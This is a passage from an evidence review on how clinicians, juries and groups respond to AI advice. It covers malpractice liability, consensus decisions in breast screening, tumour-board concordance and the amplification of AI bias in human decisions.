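A second reading can therefore make disagreement with an AI look more careful, even when it leads to the same wrong answer. It might also help the patient, if the radiologist actually looks again rather than just recording that she did. But according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too. The experiment also doesn't show what real juries will decide after hearing witnesses and lawyers and deliberating together.

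### Following a wrong AI also carries risk

Agreeing with an AI does not protect a doctor legally. In the brain-bleed case, half of the jurors found against the radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake, only slightly fewer than when no AI was involved.

The *NEJM AI* trial covered only missed abnormalities. If an AI wrongly marks a scan and the radiologist orders another test, the patient may suffer anxiety and expense but is less likely to sue over a missed disease. Fear of liability may therefore make doctors more inclined to act on an AI's alerts than to accept its "normal" results. Bernstein worries about this defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans mainly to protect themselves. A consensus meeting under the same pressure might recall more healthy women without becoming more willing to dismiss a suspicious image.

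The comparison is different for treatment decisions, because an AI may recommend something that departs from standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 US adults. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new US participants and extended it to Germany, where courts usually appoint independent medical experts whose opinions carry great weight. They collected their data in 2023 and 2024.

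Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7. The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | US public | German public | German physicians |
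|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judged physicians less favourably for rejecting standard-care advice than for accepting it, but judged them about equally for accepting or rejecting nonstandard advice. In the US ratings, the physician's decision to give either dose seemed 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended that dose. A physician who rejected nonstandard advice lost this increase, but giving standard care raised the rating by almost as much. It is therefore only partly true that a physician can safely overrule an AI whose advice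 departs from standard care.

The pattern was less regular in Germany. The AI's agreement made a significant difference among the German public only when the physician gave the standard dose, and among German physicians only when the dose was nonstandard. The differences were also modest. Even physicians who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice received average ratings above the midpoint of 4.

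The experiment used a single case, and the final analysis excluded about 43% of participants because they did not finish the survey or failed attention checks. It measured how reasonable a decision seemed, so it cannot show how often a court would find a physician negligent. The German physicians' ratings are still relevant to teams because they show how doctors judge another doctor. These physicians were more lenient than the public overall, but they too thought worse of a colleague who had rejected standard-care advice from an AI. A junior doctor who expects her seniors to react this way has a reason to go along with the AI, even if she never thinks about a lawsuit.

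*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a warning from Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends clinicians, that doctors could face negligence claims for rejecting an appropriate AI output or for following an inappropriate one. In England and Wales, the law that makes manufacturers liable for defective products generally does not cover standalone software, although the Law Commission plans to review that law. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

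### Is this normative influence?

The threat of a lawsuit fits the definition of normative influence because it makes standing out risky, even though any penalty would come from outside the team, perhaps years after the meeting. A doctor who privately thinks an AI is wrong but orders the scan it suggests because of what a jury might say is complying without being persuaded.

The jury experiments measured only how people judge doctors, not whether doctors change their decisions as a result. A doctor may not know how jurors react to AI, or may worry more about the patient than about being sued. Even if fear of liability affects decisions, its effect will be hard to separate from informational influence, since a doctor may follow an accurate AI both because it is usually right and because ignoring it would look bad in court. An experiment could separate the two by giving clinicians the same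 cases and AI advice, but telling only some of them that the law protects them if they overrule the AI.

Legal pressure may also fall unevenly within a team. If five people discuss a patient and one physician signs the decision, she has the most to fear from a record showing that the team overruled an AI. She may side with the AI even when the other four have good reasons to reject it. But jurors might see a decision by five specialists as more careful than one person's, just as they were more lenient after a second reading. The mock juries judged only individual radiologists and physicians, so both effects are conjecture.

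In November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy intended to reduce doctors' legal risk when they disagree with an AI. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will campaign for laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. If some US states pass such laws and others do not, researchers could compare how often doctors overrule the same AI before and after the change. That would show whether fear of liability affects clinical decisions, which studies of jurors' opinions do not measure.

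## Records from breast screening and tumour boards

Breast screening is one of the few settings where researchers can measure how real teams respond to an AI. Programmes record who flagged each mammogram, what the consensus meeting decided and which women turned out to have cancer. These records suggest that teams dismiss an AI's warnings more readily than a colleague's. They provide much less information about the cancers that the readers and the AI all miss. Research on tumour boards is even less informative, because most studies measure only how often an AI gives the same answer as the board.

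### Who flagged the mammogram

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which ran in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and an AI program independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three found something suspicious, radiologists discussed the case. They discussed 5,489 examinations and recalled 1,348 women.

In 2025 Karin Dembrower and colleagues published an analysis in *Radiology* that sorted these discussions by who or what had flagged the case. The table draws on two reports of the analysis, AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The last column is calculated from their figures.

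| Who flagged the case | Cases discussed | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 cases discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI alone | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | about 480 | 82.6% | 34.2% | about 280 |

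The meetings recalled women flagged by a single radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI. Yet they found 19 cancers among the women flagged by the AI and nine among those flagged by a single radiologist, after discussing almost the same number of cases from each group.

A second flag also raised the recall rate more when it came from a radiologist than when it came from the AI. If one radiologist had already flagged a case, a flag from the other raised the rate from 14.2% to 57.2%, while a flag from the AI raised it to 38.6%. But the cases flagged by one radiologist and the AI produced about 61 cancers, compared with nine for the cases flagged by both radiologists. Dembrower and colleagues concluded that the meetings showed a "differential reliance on decision support", depending on whether it came from the AI or a colleague.

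The 2.5% figure suggests that those at the meetings could have treated the AI's "normal" result as a reason for doubt, and usually did not. Two radiologists can easily raise the same false alarm, since people's errors often resemble other people's more than they resemble an AI's. But the figure does not mean that agreement between radiologists is worthless. The two-radiologist group contains only cases that the AI had passed as normal, and an AI that catches most cancers will leave few in such a group. Among recalled women whose cases the AI had flagged as well, more than a third had cancer.

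The trial also counted cancers only in women who were recalled. If any of the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged had cancer but were not recalled, the table omits those cancers. This gap cannot explain why a second flag from the AI led to so many more cancers being found than one from a second radiologist, because the meetings recalled more of the two-radiologist group and so had a better chance of finding its cancers.

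It is harder to say whether the meetings should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The researchers acknowledge that radiologists may find the signs in these images harder to see, so a low recall rate need not reflect distrust of the AI. The meetings may have picked out the few cases with visible signs, which would explain why so many of those women had cancer. Of the 86 women recalled, 19 (22%) had cancer, but we cannot infer from this how many cancers would have been found by recalling another 86.

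Some of the AI's advantage came from cancers that had not yet become invasive. When the researchers counted only invasive cancers, the yield fell from 22% to 13% for the AI alone and from 3.4% to 3.1% for one radiologist. The AI's yield was still about four times the radiologist's.

Counting interval cancers, which are found between screenings, could show how many cancers were wrongly dismissed at the meetings. In March 2025, AuntMinnie reported that the researchers still planned to do this once enough time had passed.

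*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the trial's main result: one radiologist and the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with AI, according to Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist*. People at its meetings can therefore no longer rely on agreement between two radiologists, which they had trusted more than agreement between a radiologist and the AI.

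### AI-only flags in other programmes

The German programme that Lehnen and colleagues studied and the British one in GEMINI (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*), both described earlier, also recorded what happened to cases that only the AI had flagged. The German figures below come from subtracting the results of double reading from those of all three readers.

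| Study | AI-only flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,886 | 86 (5%) | 19 | 10 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 12 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4%) | 11 | 8 |

The German meetings recalled these women at nearly four times the rate of the Swedish meetings, but found about the same number of cancers per flag. If the Swedish meetings had dismissed many cancers that further tests would have revealed, the German meetings should have found more. The comparison is only weak evidence that the Swedish meetings dismissed few cancers, because the studies used different AI systems and thresholds and found few cancers.

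In GEMINI, about 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. The paper concludes that senior readers could critically assess the AI's opinion and quickly override it. Speed alone doesn't show that, since a reader who had stopped taking the AI seriously would also be quick. Better evidence is that the readers dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not considered.

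### Arbitration with a known outcome

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could check what happened to the women whom arbitrators did not recall. They used old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, 45,602 of whom remained after exclusions, and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

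For each woman, the researchers paired the original first reader's decision once with the original second reader's decision and once with that of an AI from Google. They applied each centre's usual rule for arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. They looked at the images first, and then saw the first reader's opinion together with either the second reader's opinion or the AI's marks.

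The table shows how many women each combination flagged and how many were still recalled after arbitration. The cancer counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Two humans: flagged → recalled | Human and AI: flagged → recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
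| Women without cancer (44,879) | 8.7% → 3.5% | 11.8% → 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the human and the AI had flagged 124 of the cancers that the programme originally found only later, more than twice as many as the two humans. After arbitration, the counts were 31 for the human and the AI and 21 for the two humans. Arbitration also removed most of the false alarms, which is its main purpose. Overall, the two pairs performed about equally well.

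The arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 93 women with cancer. They correctly overruled it for 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI had flagged, so 96% of their decisions to overrule it were right. A high percentage was likely anyway, because most of the AI's flags were false alarms and even arbitrators who dismissed flags at random would usually have been right.

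A better test is whether the arbitrators overruled the AI less often when it was right. The AI had flagged about 105 of the 371 later cancers, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or about 76%, compared with 74% of its false alarms. So on these difficult cancers, they did not distinguish correct flags from false ones.

The arbitrators often had good reasons to reject a correct flag. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had pointed only to the wrong place, where an arbitrator would have found nothing. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and these were the clearest missed opportunities. Earlier images may also have misled the arbitrators, because a slow-growing cancer may show little change from one screening to the next. These images were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the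 AI cases in arbitration.

After the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's account of the research, calls for work to build experts' trust and make the AI's results easier to explain. More trust alone could make things worse. The arbitrators already recalled 817 healthy women whom the AI had flagged, and they would have recalled many more if they had accepted its flags more readily in all cases.

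*Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024), an earlier simulation using 108,970 screening examinations from Western Australia, shows how much the benefit of an AI reader depends on arbitration. For the AI to be very likely to increase the number of cancers found, arbitrators would have had to recall at least 63% of the interval cancers on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed, even if they recalled all other cancers. The London arbitrators kept only 12 (about 27%) of the 44 interval cancers that reached them or had already been flagged by both readers, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

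In the London study, the arbitrators made decisions that affected no patients, so they had no reason to fear blame for overruling the AI. This limits what the study can show about over-trust.

### The cases nobody discusses

Only cases that at least one reader has flagged go to a consensus meeting. In ScreenTrustCAD, all three readers passed the examinations of about 90% of the women as normal, so these were not discussed. If all the readers miss a cancer, the examination gets no further review.

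Studies can easily overlook these shared misses. Lehnen and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for two radiologists and the AI, but that figure covers only the 115 cancers that at least one of the three had flagged.

The radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI flagged 92 of these, or 88%. The AI also found ten that the radiologists had missed. If the AI's errors were independent of theirs, it would have caught about 88% of the cancers they missed as well, so by a rough estimate all three readers would have overlooked only one or two.

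The German programme's record suggests a much larger number. According to Lehnen and colleagues, the programme detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. At 71%, the 105 cancers would be out of about 148, and around 33 would have escaped both the radiologists and the AI. That estimate assumes the older detection rate still applied. It also includes cancers that no reader could have found, because they were too small to see or grew after the screening. Even so, the overlap among the cancers that readers find is a poor guide to how many they all miss.

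In the London data, the first reader and the AI both left 247 of the 371 later cancers (67%) unflagged. Two human readers both left 320 (86%) unflagged, so the AI reduced the number of cancers that never reached a discussion. Arbitrators then dismissed most of the extra cancers that reached them.

Other studies have found that an AI would flag only a minority of the cancers radiologists miss. Allegretto's *AI reduces false-negative rates on screening DBT* describes a study in which an AI correctly located about a third of interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that an AI located only three of 18 such cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. This is partly because the same images are difficult for both radiologists and AI. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading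 shows success in breast cancer screening* covers research by Sarah Verboom, who found that radiologists made more mistakes on examinations where an AI was uncertain.

Replacing a human reader with an AI can also create new misses. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion to the London study, two human readers had detected 40 cancers that a human and an AI together missed, 35 of them high-risk. Lehnen and colleagues found that all nine invasive cancers detected only by the AI were of a type that usually grows slowly, while the 13 cancers the AI missed included four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. A total count of cancers found would hide this difference in type.

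A more sensitive test can reveal some of what the readers miss. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm used a different kind of AI to estimate the risk that each of 59,810 women with normal mammogram results had a cancer the mammogram had not revealed. Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that the AI classified 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined a trial that randomly offered some an MRI scan and the others only the usual screening.

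Over 27 months, late detection occurred in 26 per 1,000 women who were not offered MRI and in 5 per 1,000 who were. Late detection meant an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000. Some women with "normal" results therefore have cancers that doctors could find with another test. The AI is still a research tool and is not approved for clinical use, and the trial has not yet shown whether earlier detection saves lives.

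The Swedish MASAI trial offers some reassurance about shared misses. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which an AI sorted the examinations by risk. With the AI's help, one radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones. If the AI had made radiologists careless about apparently normal images, more interval cancers should have followed. Lund University reports 82 with the AI and 93 without it. According to HealthDay, the ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. An increase of more than 18% is therefore unlikely, though the trial did not prove that the AI reduces interval cancers. Most women in the AI group had only one human reader, so the trial shows little about what happens when a team and an AI agree.

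### Concordance with tumour boards

Studies of AI in tumour boards usually report concordance, the share of patients for whom the AI and the board recommend the same treatment. Much of the early work tested Watson for Oncology, a since-discontinued IBM system that sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018) compared the system with a tumour board in Bengaluru on 638 breast cancers and found 93% concordance. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Jie and colleagues, 2021) pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients and found 81.5% concordance overall, with the highest rate for breast cancer and the lowest for stomach cancer.

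Studies of language models have often been much smaller. In 2023 Sorin and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with a breast tumour board on seven of ten patients. The 16 matches out of 17 in the Mainz study amount to 94%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be as low as 71%.

These figures also depend on what counts as a match. Somashekhar and colleagues counted a match whenever the system rated the board's choice as "recommended" or "for consideration", so the system could match the board even if it preferred a different treatment. Agreement is also easier to reach on a question with two possible answers, such as cure or palliation, than on a full treatment plan. If a board recommends surgery for 80% of its patients, a program that always recommends surgery will reach 80% concordance without using any information about them.

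Even when measured strictly, concordance is a poor guide to how often the AI is right. Suppose each patient has one best treatment and the board chooses it 80% of the time. An AI with 93% concordance could be right in anything from 73% to 87% of cases, depending on which of them is right when they disagree. An AI with only 70% concordance could be more accurate, with up to 90% of cases right, if it chose the best treatment in every case the board got wrong.

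High concordance can also encourage over-trust. A board told that an AI agrees with experts 93% of the time may mistake that figure for the AI's accuracy, and then treat the AI's agreement with the board as confirmation. That would be riskiest if the AI had learned the experts' mistakes from their past decisions.

Like breast screening, the Bengaluru study did not recheck cases of agreement. Some of the board's decisions dated from before newer treatments became available, so the board reviewed them again without seeing Watson's recommendations, but only where it had disagreed with Watson. This second review could only raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged. The study therefore does not show whether the board would also have changed its mind about the patients on whom it had agreed with Watson.

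It is harder to establish whether a treatment recommendation was correct than whether a screening result was. A woman's later diagnosis can show that a mammogram reader missed a cancer, but nobody can observe how a patient who had surgery would have fared with radiotherapy. Researchers could ask independent specialists to judge the tumour board's and the AI's recommendations without knowing the source of each. They would need to include cases where the board and the AI agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

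## Evidence on whether teams with an AI amplify bias

Screening records show how many cancers a team and an AI miss, but the total does not show which patients had them. If the missed cancers occur mainly in one age or ethnic group, the team is biased even if its overall accuracy is high. People who worry that an AI will worsen this bias often say it will "amplify bias", which can mean three different things.

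### Three claims about bias

Bias amplification means that a team and an AI together show a larger bias than either shows alone. This is different from a team's decisions moving towards the AI's systematic errors, which can happen without amplification, and from the team continuing to make those errors after the AI is gone.

The table gives invented rates at which a team and an AI miss a disease in younger and older patients.

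| | Younger patients missed | Older patients missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team alone | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| AI alone | 8% | 18% | 10 points |
| Team with the AI, if it takes over the bias | 9% | 16% | 7 points |
| Team after the AI is removed, if the bias persists | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| Team with the AI, if the two amplify the bias | 8% | 22% | 14 points |

When the team adopts the AI's bias, the team's gap grows from 4 to 7 points, which is still smaller than the 10-point gap the AI would have had alone. Researchers who compared the team only with its own earlier record might call this amplification.

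If a team copies the AI in the same share of cases for every patient group, its gap between groups will fall between the AI's gap and the one the team would have without the AI. To amplify bias, the team must do something else, such as accepting the AI's "normal" results more readily for older patients.

The rule for combining opinions can also amplify bias. Suppose the team's and the AI's errors are independent, and a patient gets further tests only if both suspect the disease. Together they would miss 17% of younger patients and 29% of older ones, a gap of 12 points. If a patient got further tests when either suspected the disease, they would miss only 0.8% and 2.5%, a gap of less than two points. But they would miss older patients three times as often as younger ones, compared with 1.4 times for the team alone. Whether bias has grown can therefore depend on whether a study reports differences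 or ratios.

In the Swedish screening trial, consensus meetings dismissed most cases flagged by only one reader, which made them closer to a rule that requires both readers to flag a case. The published figures do not show whether the dismissed cancers were more common in some groups of women than in others.

### Taking over an AI's errors

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested the first two claims in three experiments with students and online participants. The participants pretended to diagnose an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. Some saw a label above each image, supposedly from an AI. The labels were wrong for every image whose cells were split 40 to 60 in one particular direction, and correct for all the others.

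The task was easy, and people working alone rarely made mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the images that the AI always got wrong.

| | Without an AI | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (169 students) | 7% | 22% | not tested |
| Experiment 2 (199 online participants) | 6% | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 3 (197 online participants) | 7% | 37% | 33% |

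People adopted part of the AI's bias but did not amplify it. They rejected its wrong label most of the time, and their error rate on these images was far below the AI's 100%.

In the third experiment, half of the participants classified 40 images alone before the AI was switched on. Vicente and Matute had expected this practice to protect these participants, but their error rate on the critical images rose from 7% to 37%. About 81% of all participants in the experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that an AI is sometimes wrong is evidently not enough to stop people from following its errors.

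The bias in these experiments concerned a type of image, not a group of people, but it would become a disparity between patients if such images came more often from one group, such as older women. Vicente and Matute also describe a study by Adam and colleagues that tested social bias more directly. Experts and non-experts decided how to respond to mental-health emergencies, and biased recommendations strongly influenced both groups. Participants who received no recommendations made unbiased decisions.

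The meaningless label in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues likewise led physicians to treat two groups of patients differently.

Hospitals cannot assume that an AI's explanations will protect patients from its bias. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians systematically biased models with and without explanations, to test whether the explanations helped them catch the bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that the wider research on explanations has mixed results. Explanations helped in some studies, but in others they did not reduce over-reliance or even increased it. The paper also cites a recent meta-analysis, which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together.

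### Errors that continue without the AI

In the second experiment of 2023, participants classified another 25 images after the AI was switched off. They still misclassified 18% of the critical images, compared with 5% among participants who never had the AI. In the third experiment, the error rate barely fell when the AI was removed.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. Participants may have become used to reading the label and needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned the AI's rule. The researchers also showed them images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer and had never been labelled by the AI. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 3.7 of these five images in the category that matched its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it. Inattention alone should have produced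 random answers, so this result favours the explanation that participants had learned the rule.

The researchers conclude that biased advice can influence people in the long term, but they measured its effect only minutes later. In a nearly identical 2026 experiment, the whole session took about 14 minutes. Neither experiment tested whether the errors would last until the next day. Clinicians might be more likely to unlearn the errors if they later found out which diagnoses were wrong, for example from biopsy results.

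The new experiments did confirm the short-term effect. Vicente and Matute first tested 175 students. Those who had received no information about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the critical images with its help and 19% afterwards. These students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but they apparently did not know which kinds of images it got wrong, which makes a systematic error hard to avoid.

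In the next experiment, with 198 online participants, the AI was biased towards either false alarms or missing the disease. Among participants who had received no warning, the error rate fell from 35% with the AI to 31% without it when the AI was biased towards false alarms, and stayed at 24% when it was biased towards missing disease. The difference between the two kinds of bias was not statistically significant in this experiment or in a third one with 243 people.

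There is also weak evidence that the effect persists among real clinicians. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the criteria behind the predictions. A case study cannot rule out other reasons for the change, and learning from a model is useful if the model is right.

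If bias learned from an AI persists after people stop using it, independent checks would be harder to arrange. A radiologist who reads today's mammograms without the AI may have used it all last month. If she has learned to overlook the cancers the AI misses, her agreement with a colleague who uses it is weaker evidence than it seems, even though she has not seen its output for these patients.

### How a small bias can grow

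An AI can also learn a bias from people, amplify it and pass it on to other people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements. The model chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets, which were also evenly divided.

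The model enlarged the bias because the judgements it learned from were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", nothing in the faces predicts the label, so a model matches the labels most often by always choosing "sad". Glickman and Sharot trained a model on such labels, and it always chose "sad". When they used accurate labels with the same small bias, the model's bias stayed at three percentage points.

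In the last stage, 50 new participants judged each set of faces, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the AI, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In their first answers, this rose over the session to 61.4% in the final block. They gave those answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

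The bias therefore grew from about 3 points in the people who supplied the training data to 15 in the AI and 11 in its later users. Glickman and Sharot call this amplification, which is correct if one compares the later users with the people who supplied the data. But the later users remained less biased than the AI, so on the stricter definition they had adopted much of its bias rather than amplifying it. The experiment covered one round of the loop, and a second AI trained on the later users' answers might have been even more biased.

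The same loop could occur in medicine if developers train an AI on clinicians' judgements, since clinicians often disagree about difficult cases. For example, a slight tendency to underestimate pain in one group of patients could become stronger in the AI and then in the clinicians who use it. Training on biopsy results or other reliable outcomes should reduce this risk. When trained on accurate, unbiased labels, Glickman and Sharot's model was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias.

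Participants were much less influenced by other people than by the AI. When they saw human answers instead of the AI's, their bias did not increase significantly, partly because the human answers were less biased. It also mattered whether participants believed the answers came from a person or an AI.

| Answers participants saw | How often they switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|
| AI's answers, described as an AI's | 33% |
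| AI's answers, described as a person's | 17% |
| People's answers, described as an AI's | 32% |
| People's answers, described as a person's | 11% |

The trial with Pakistani physicians left open whether wrong advice does more harm when it comes from an AI. Labeling advice as "AI" made it considerably more persuasive to lay people judging faces. The earlier chest X-ray experiment found no such difference in physicians' accuracy, so the effect may not extend to experts in their own field.

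In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. After working with it, people overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. Working with an accurate algorithm made people more accurate. The two algorithms influenced participants about equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

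Glickman and Sharot also tested a social bias. They asked 100 people to choose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Participants then viewed images of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the images. Participants chose White men 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterward, while a control group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase. The AI gave no advice, so biased output may influence people even when they don't ask an AI for a decision.

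### Group polarisation

Everyone in these experiments made decisions alone. Discussion could strengthen a bias further through group polarisation, the tendency of a group that already leans one way to lean further that way after talking. In a 1969 study, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students who had a favourable view of President de Gaulle liked him even more after a group discussion, and that their unfavourable view of Americans became more negative.

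Psychologists usually give two explanations. Members of a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side, including some that are new to them. They may also want to appear at least as committed as the others to the view the group seems to favour. Discussion also tends to focus on facts everyone already knows, which adds to the imbalance.

An AI that leans the same way as the group could contribute to both processes. Suppose a tumour board is inclined to offer older patients milder treatment than their health justifies. A language model might list five reasons for caution, including three that nobody had mentioned, and the board might treat its answer as independent support. But if someone had told the model which way the board was leaning, its answer might reflect that leaning. An AI that leaned the other way could supply the missing counterarguments and weaken polarisation.

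A group can also make more biased decisions than its members would alone, even if no one changes their opinion. Suppose two physicians each decide against intensive treatment for 60% of older patients and 40% of younger patients who are otherwise identical. An AI decides against it at the same rates, and all three judge independently. If the physicians settle disagreements by tossing a coin, their joint rates stay at 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. If they let the AI settle disagreements, the rates become 65% and 35%, a gap of 30 points. This is amplification in the strict sense, because the gap is larger than either physician or the AI had alone.

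Using the AI as a tiebreaker does not always amplify bias. If the miss rates were 14% for older patients and 10% for younger ones, it would reduce the gap from 4 percentage points to 2.5. A majority vote makes a choice more common when its members already tend to make that choice more than half the time, so the danger is greatest where the wrong decision is already the usual one.

### Race and the COMPAS groups

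The COMPAS experiment tested whether groups using a biased AI treated people less equally than individuals did. Among the defendants in the experiment who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly predicted reoffending for 44% of Black defendants and 11% of White ones. Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did and sometimes used it as a tiebreaker, so there was good reason to expect them to treat people less equally.

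Chiang and colleagues compared groups and individuals on seven measures of fairness. Each individual or group judged three Black and three White defendants, and the same proportion of Black and White defendants had reoffended. The table shows the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for White defendants, in percentage points, so zero means equal treatment.

| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
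| Predicted to reoffend | +8.9 | +8.3 |
| Predicted to reoffend, when profiles differed only in race | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Prediction was correct | −14.0 | −1.8 |
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend | +18.8 | +12.0 |
| Wrongly predicted not to reoffend | +7.5 | −6.5 |
| Followed the AI when it predicted reoffending | −10.3 | −5.3 |
| Followed the AI when it predicted no reoffending | −9.7 | −1.6 |

Only the difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Individuals predicted correctly for 48% of Black defendants and 62% of White defendants, while groups did so for 57% and 59%. The gap narrowed mostly because groups were more accurate for Black defendants, but also because they were slightly less accurate for White defendants.

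This single result should not carry much weight, because the researchers had three main measures of fair decisions and did not correct the accuracy result for testing all three. It would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance under the kind of correction they applied to four of the other measures. Still, all seven gaps were closer to zero in groups than in individuals, so there is no sign that discussion made people less fair. The measures overlap, so the seven gaps are not separate pieces of evidence.

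Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups relied on the AI selectively, and they cite earlier research in which discussion reduced bias. A simpler explanation may be that the more often people copy an AI, the closer their accuracy for each race gets to the AI's. If COMPAS was about equally accurate overall for Black and White defendants, copying it would narrow the gap in people's accuracy between the two races, even though its false alarms fell mostly on Black defendants.

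The gap in false alarms is a better test of amplification because COMPAS's own gap is known. The gap was 33 points for COMPAS alone, 19 for individuals who used it and 12 for groups who did, so neither individuals nor groups amplified the AI's bias on this measure. But the experiment did not include a comparison with groups that had no AI, so it cannot show whether COMPAS made the groups more biased than they would otherwise have been.

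A group's make-up may also affect the direction of its bias. When two profiles differed only in race, the few diverse groups were 23 points less likely to predict that the Black defendant would reoffend, while the other groups were about 4 points more likely to predict it.

### What is missing for clinical teams

None of the studies reported here measured disparities between patients when intact clinical teams worked with and without an AI. The claim that teams with an AI amplify bias is therefore inferred from experiments on individuals, a feedback loop among online participants and research on groups without AI. The one experiment that compared groups and individuals using a biased AI is, if anything, evidence against that claim.

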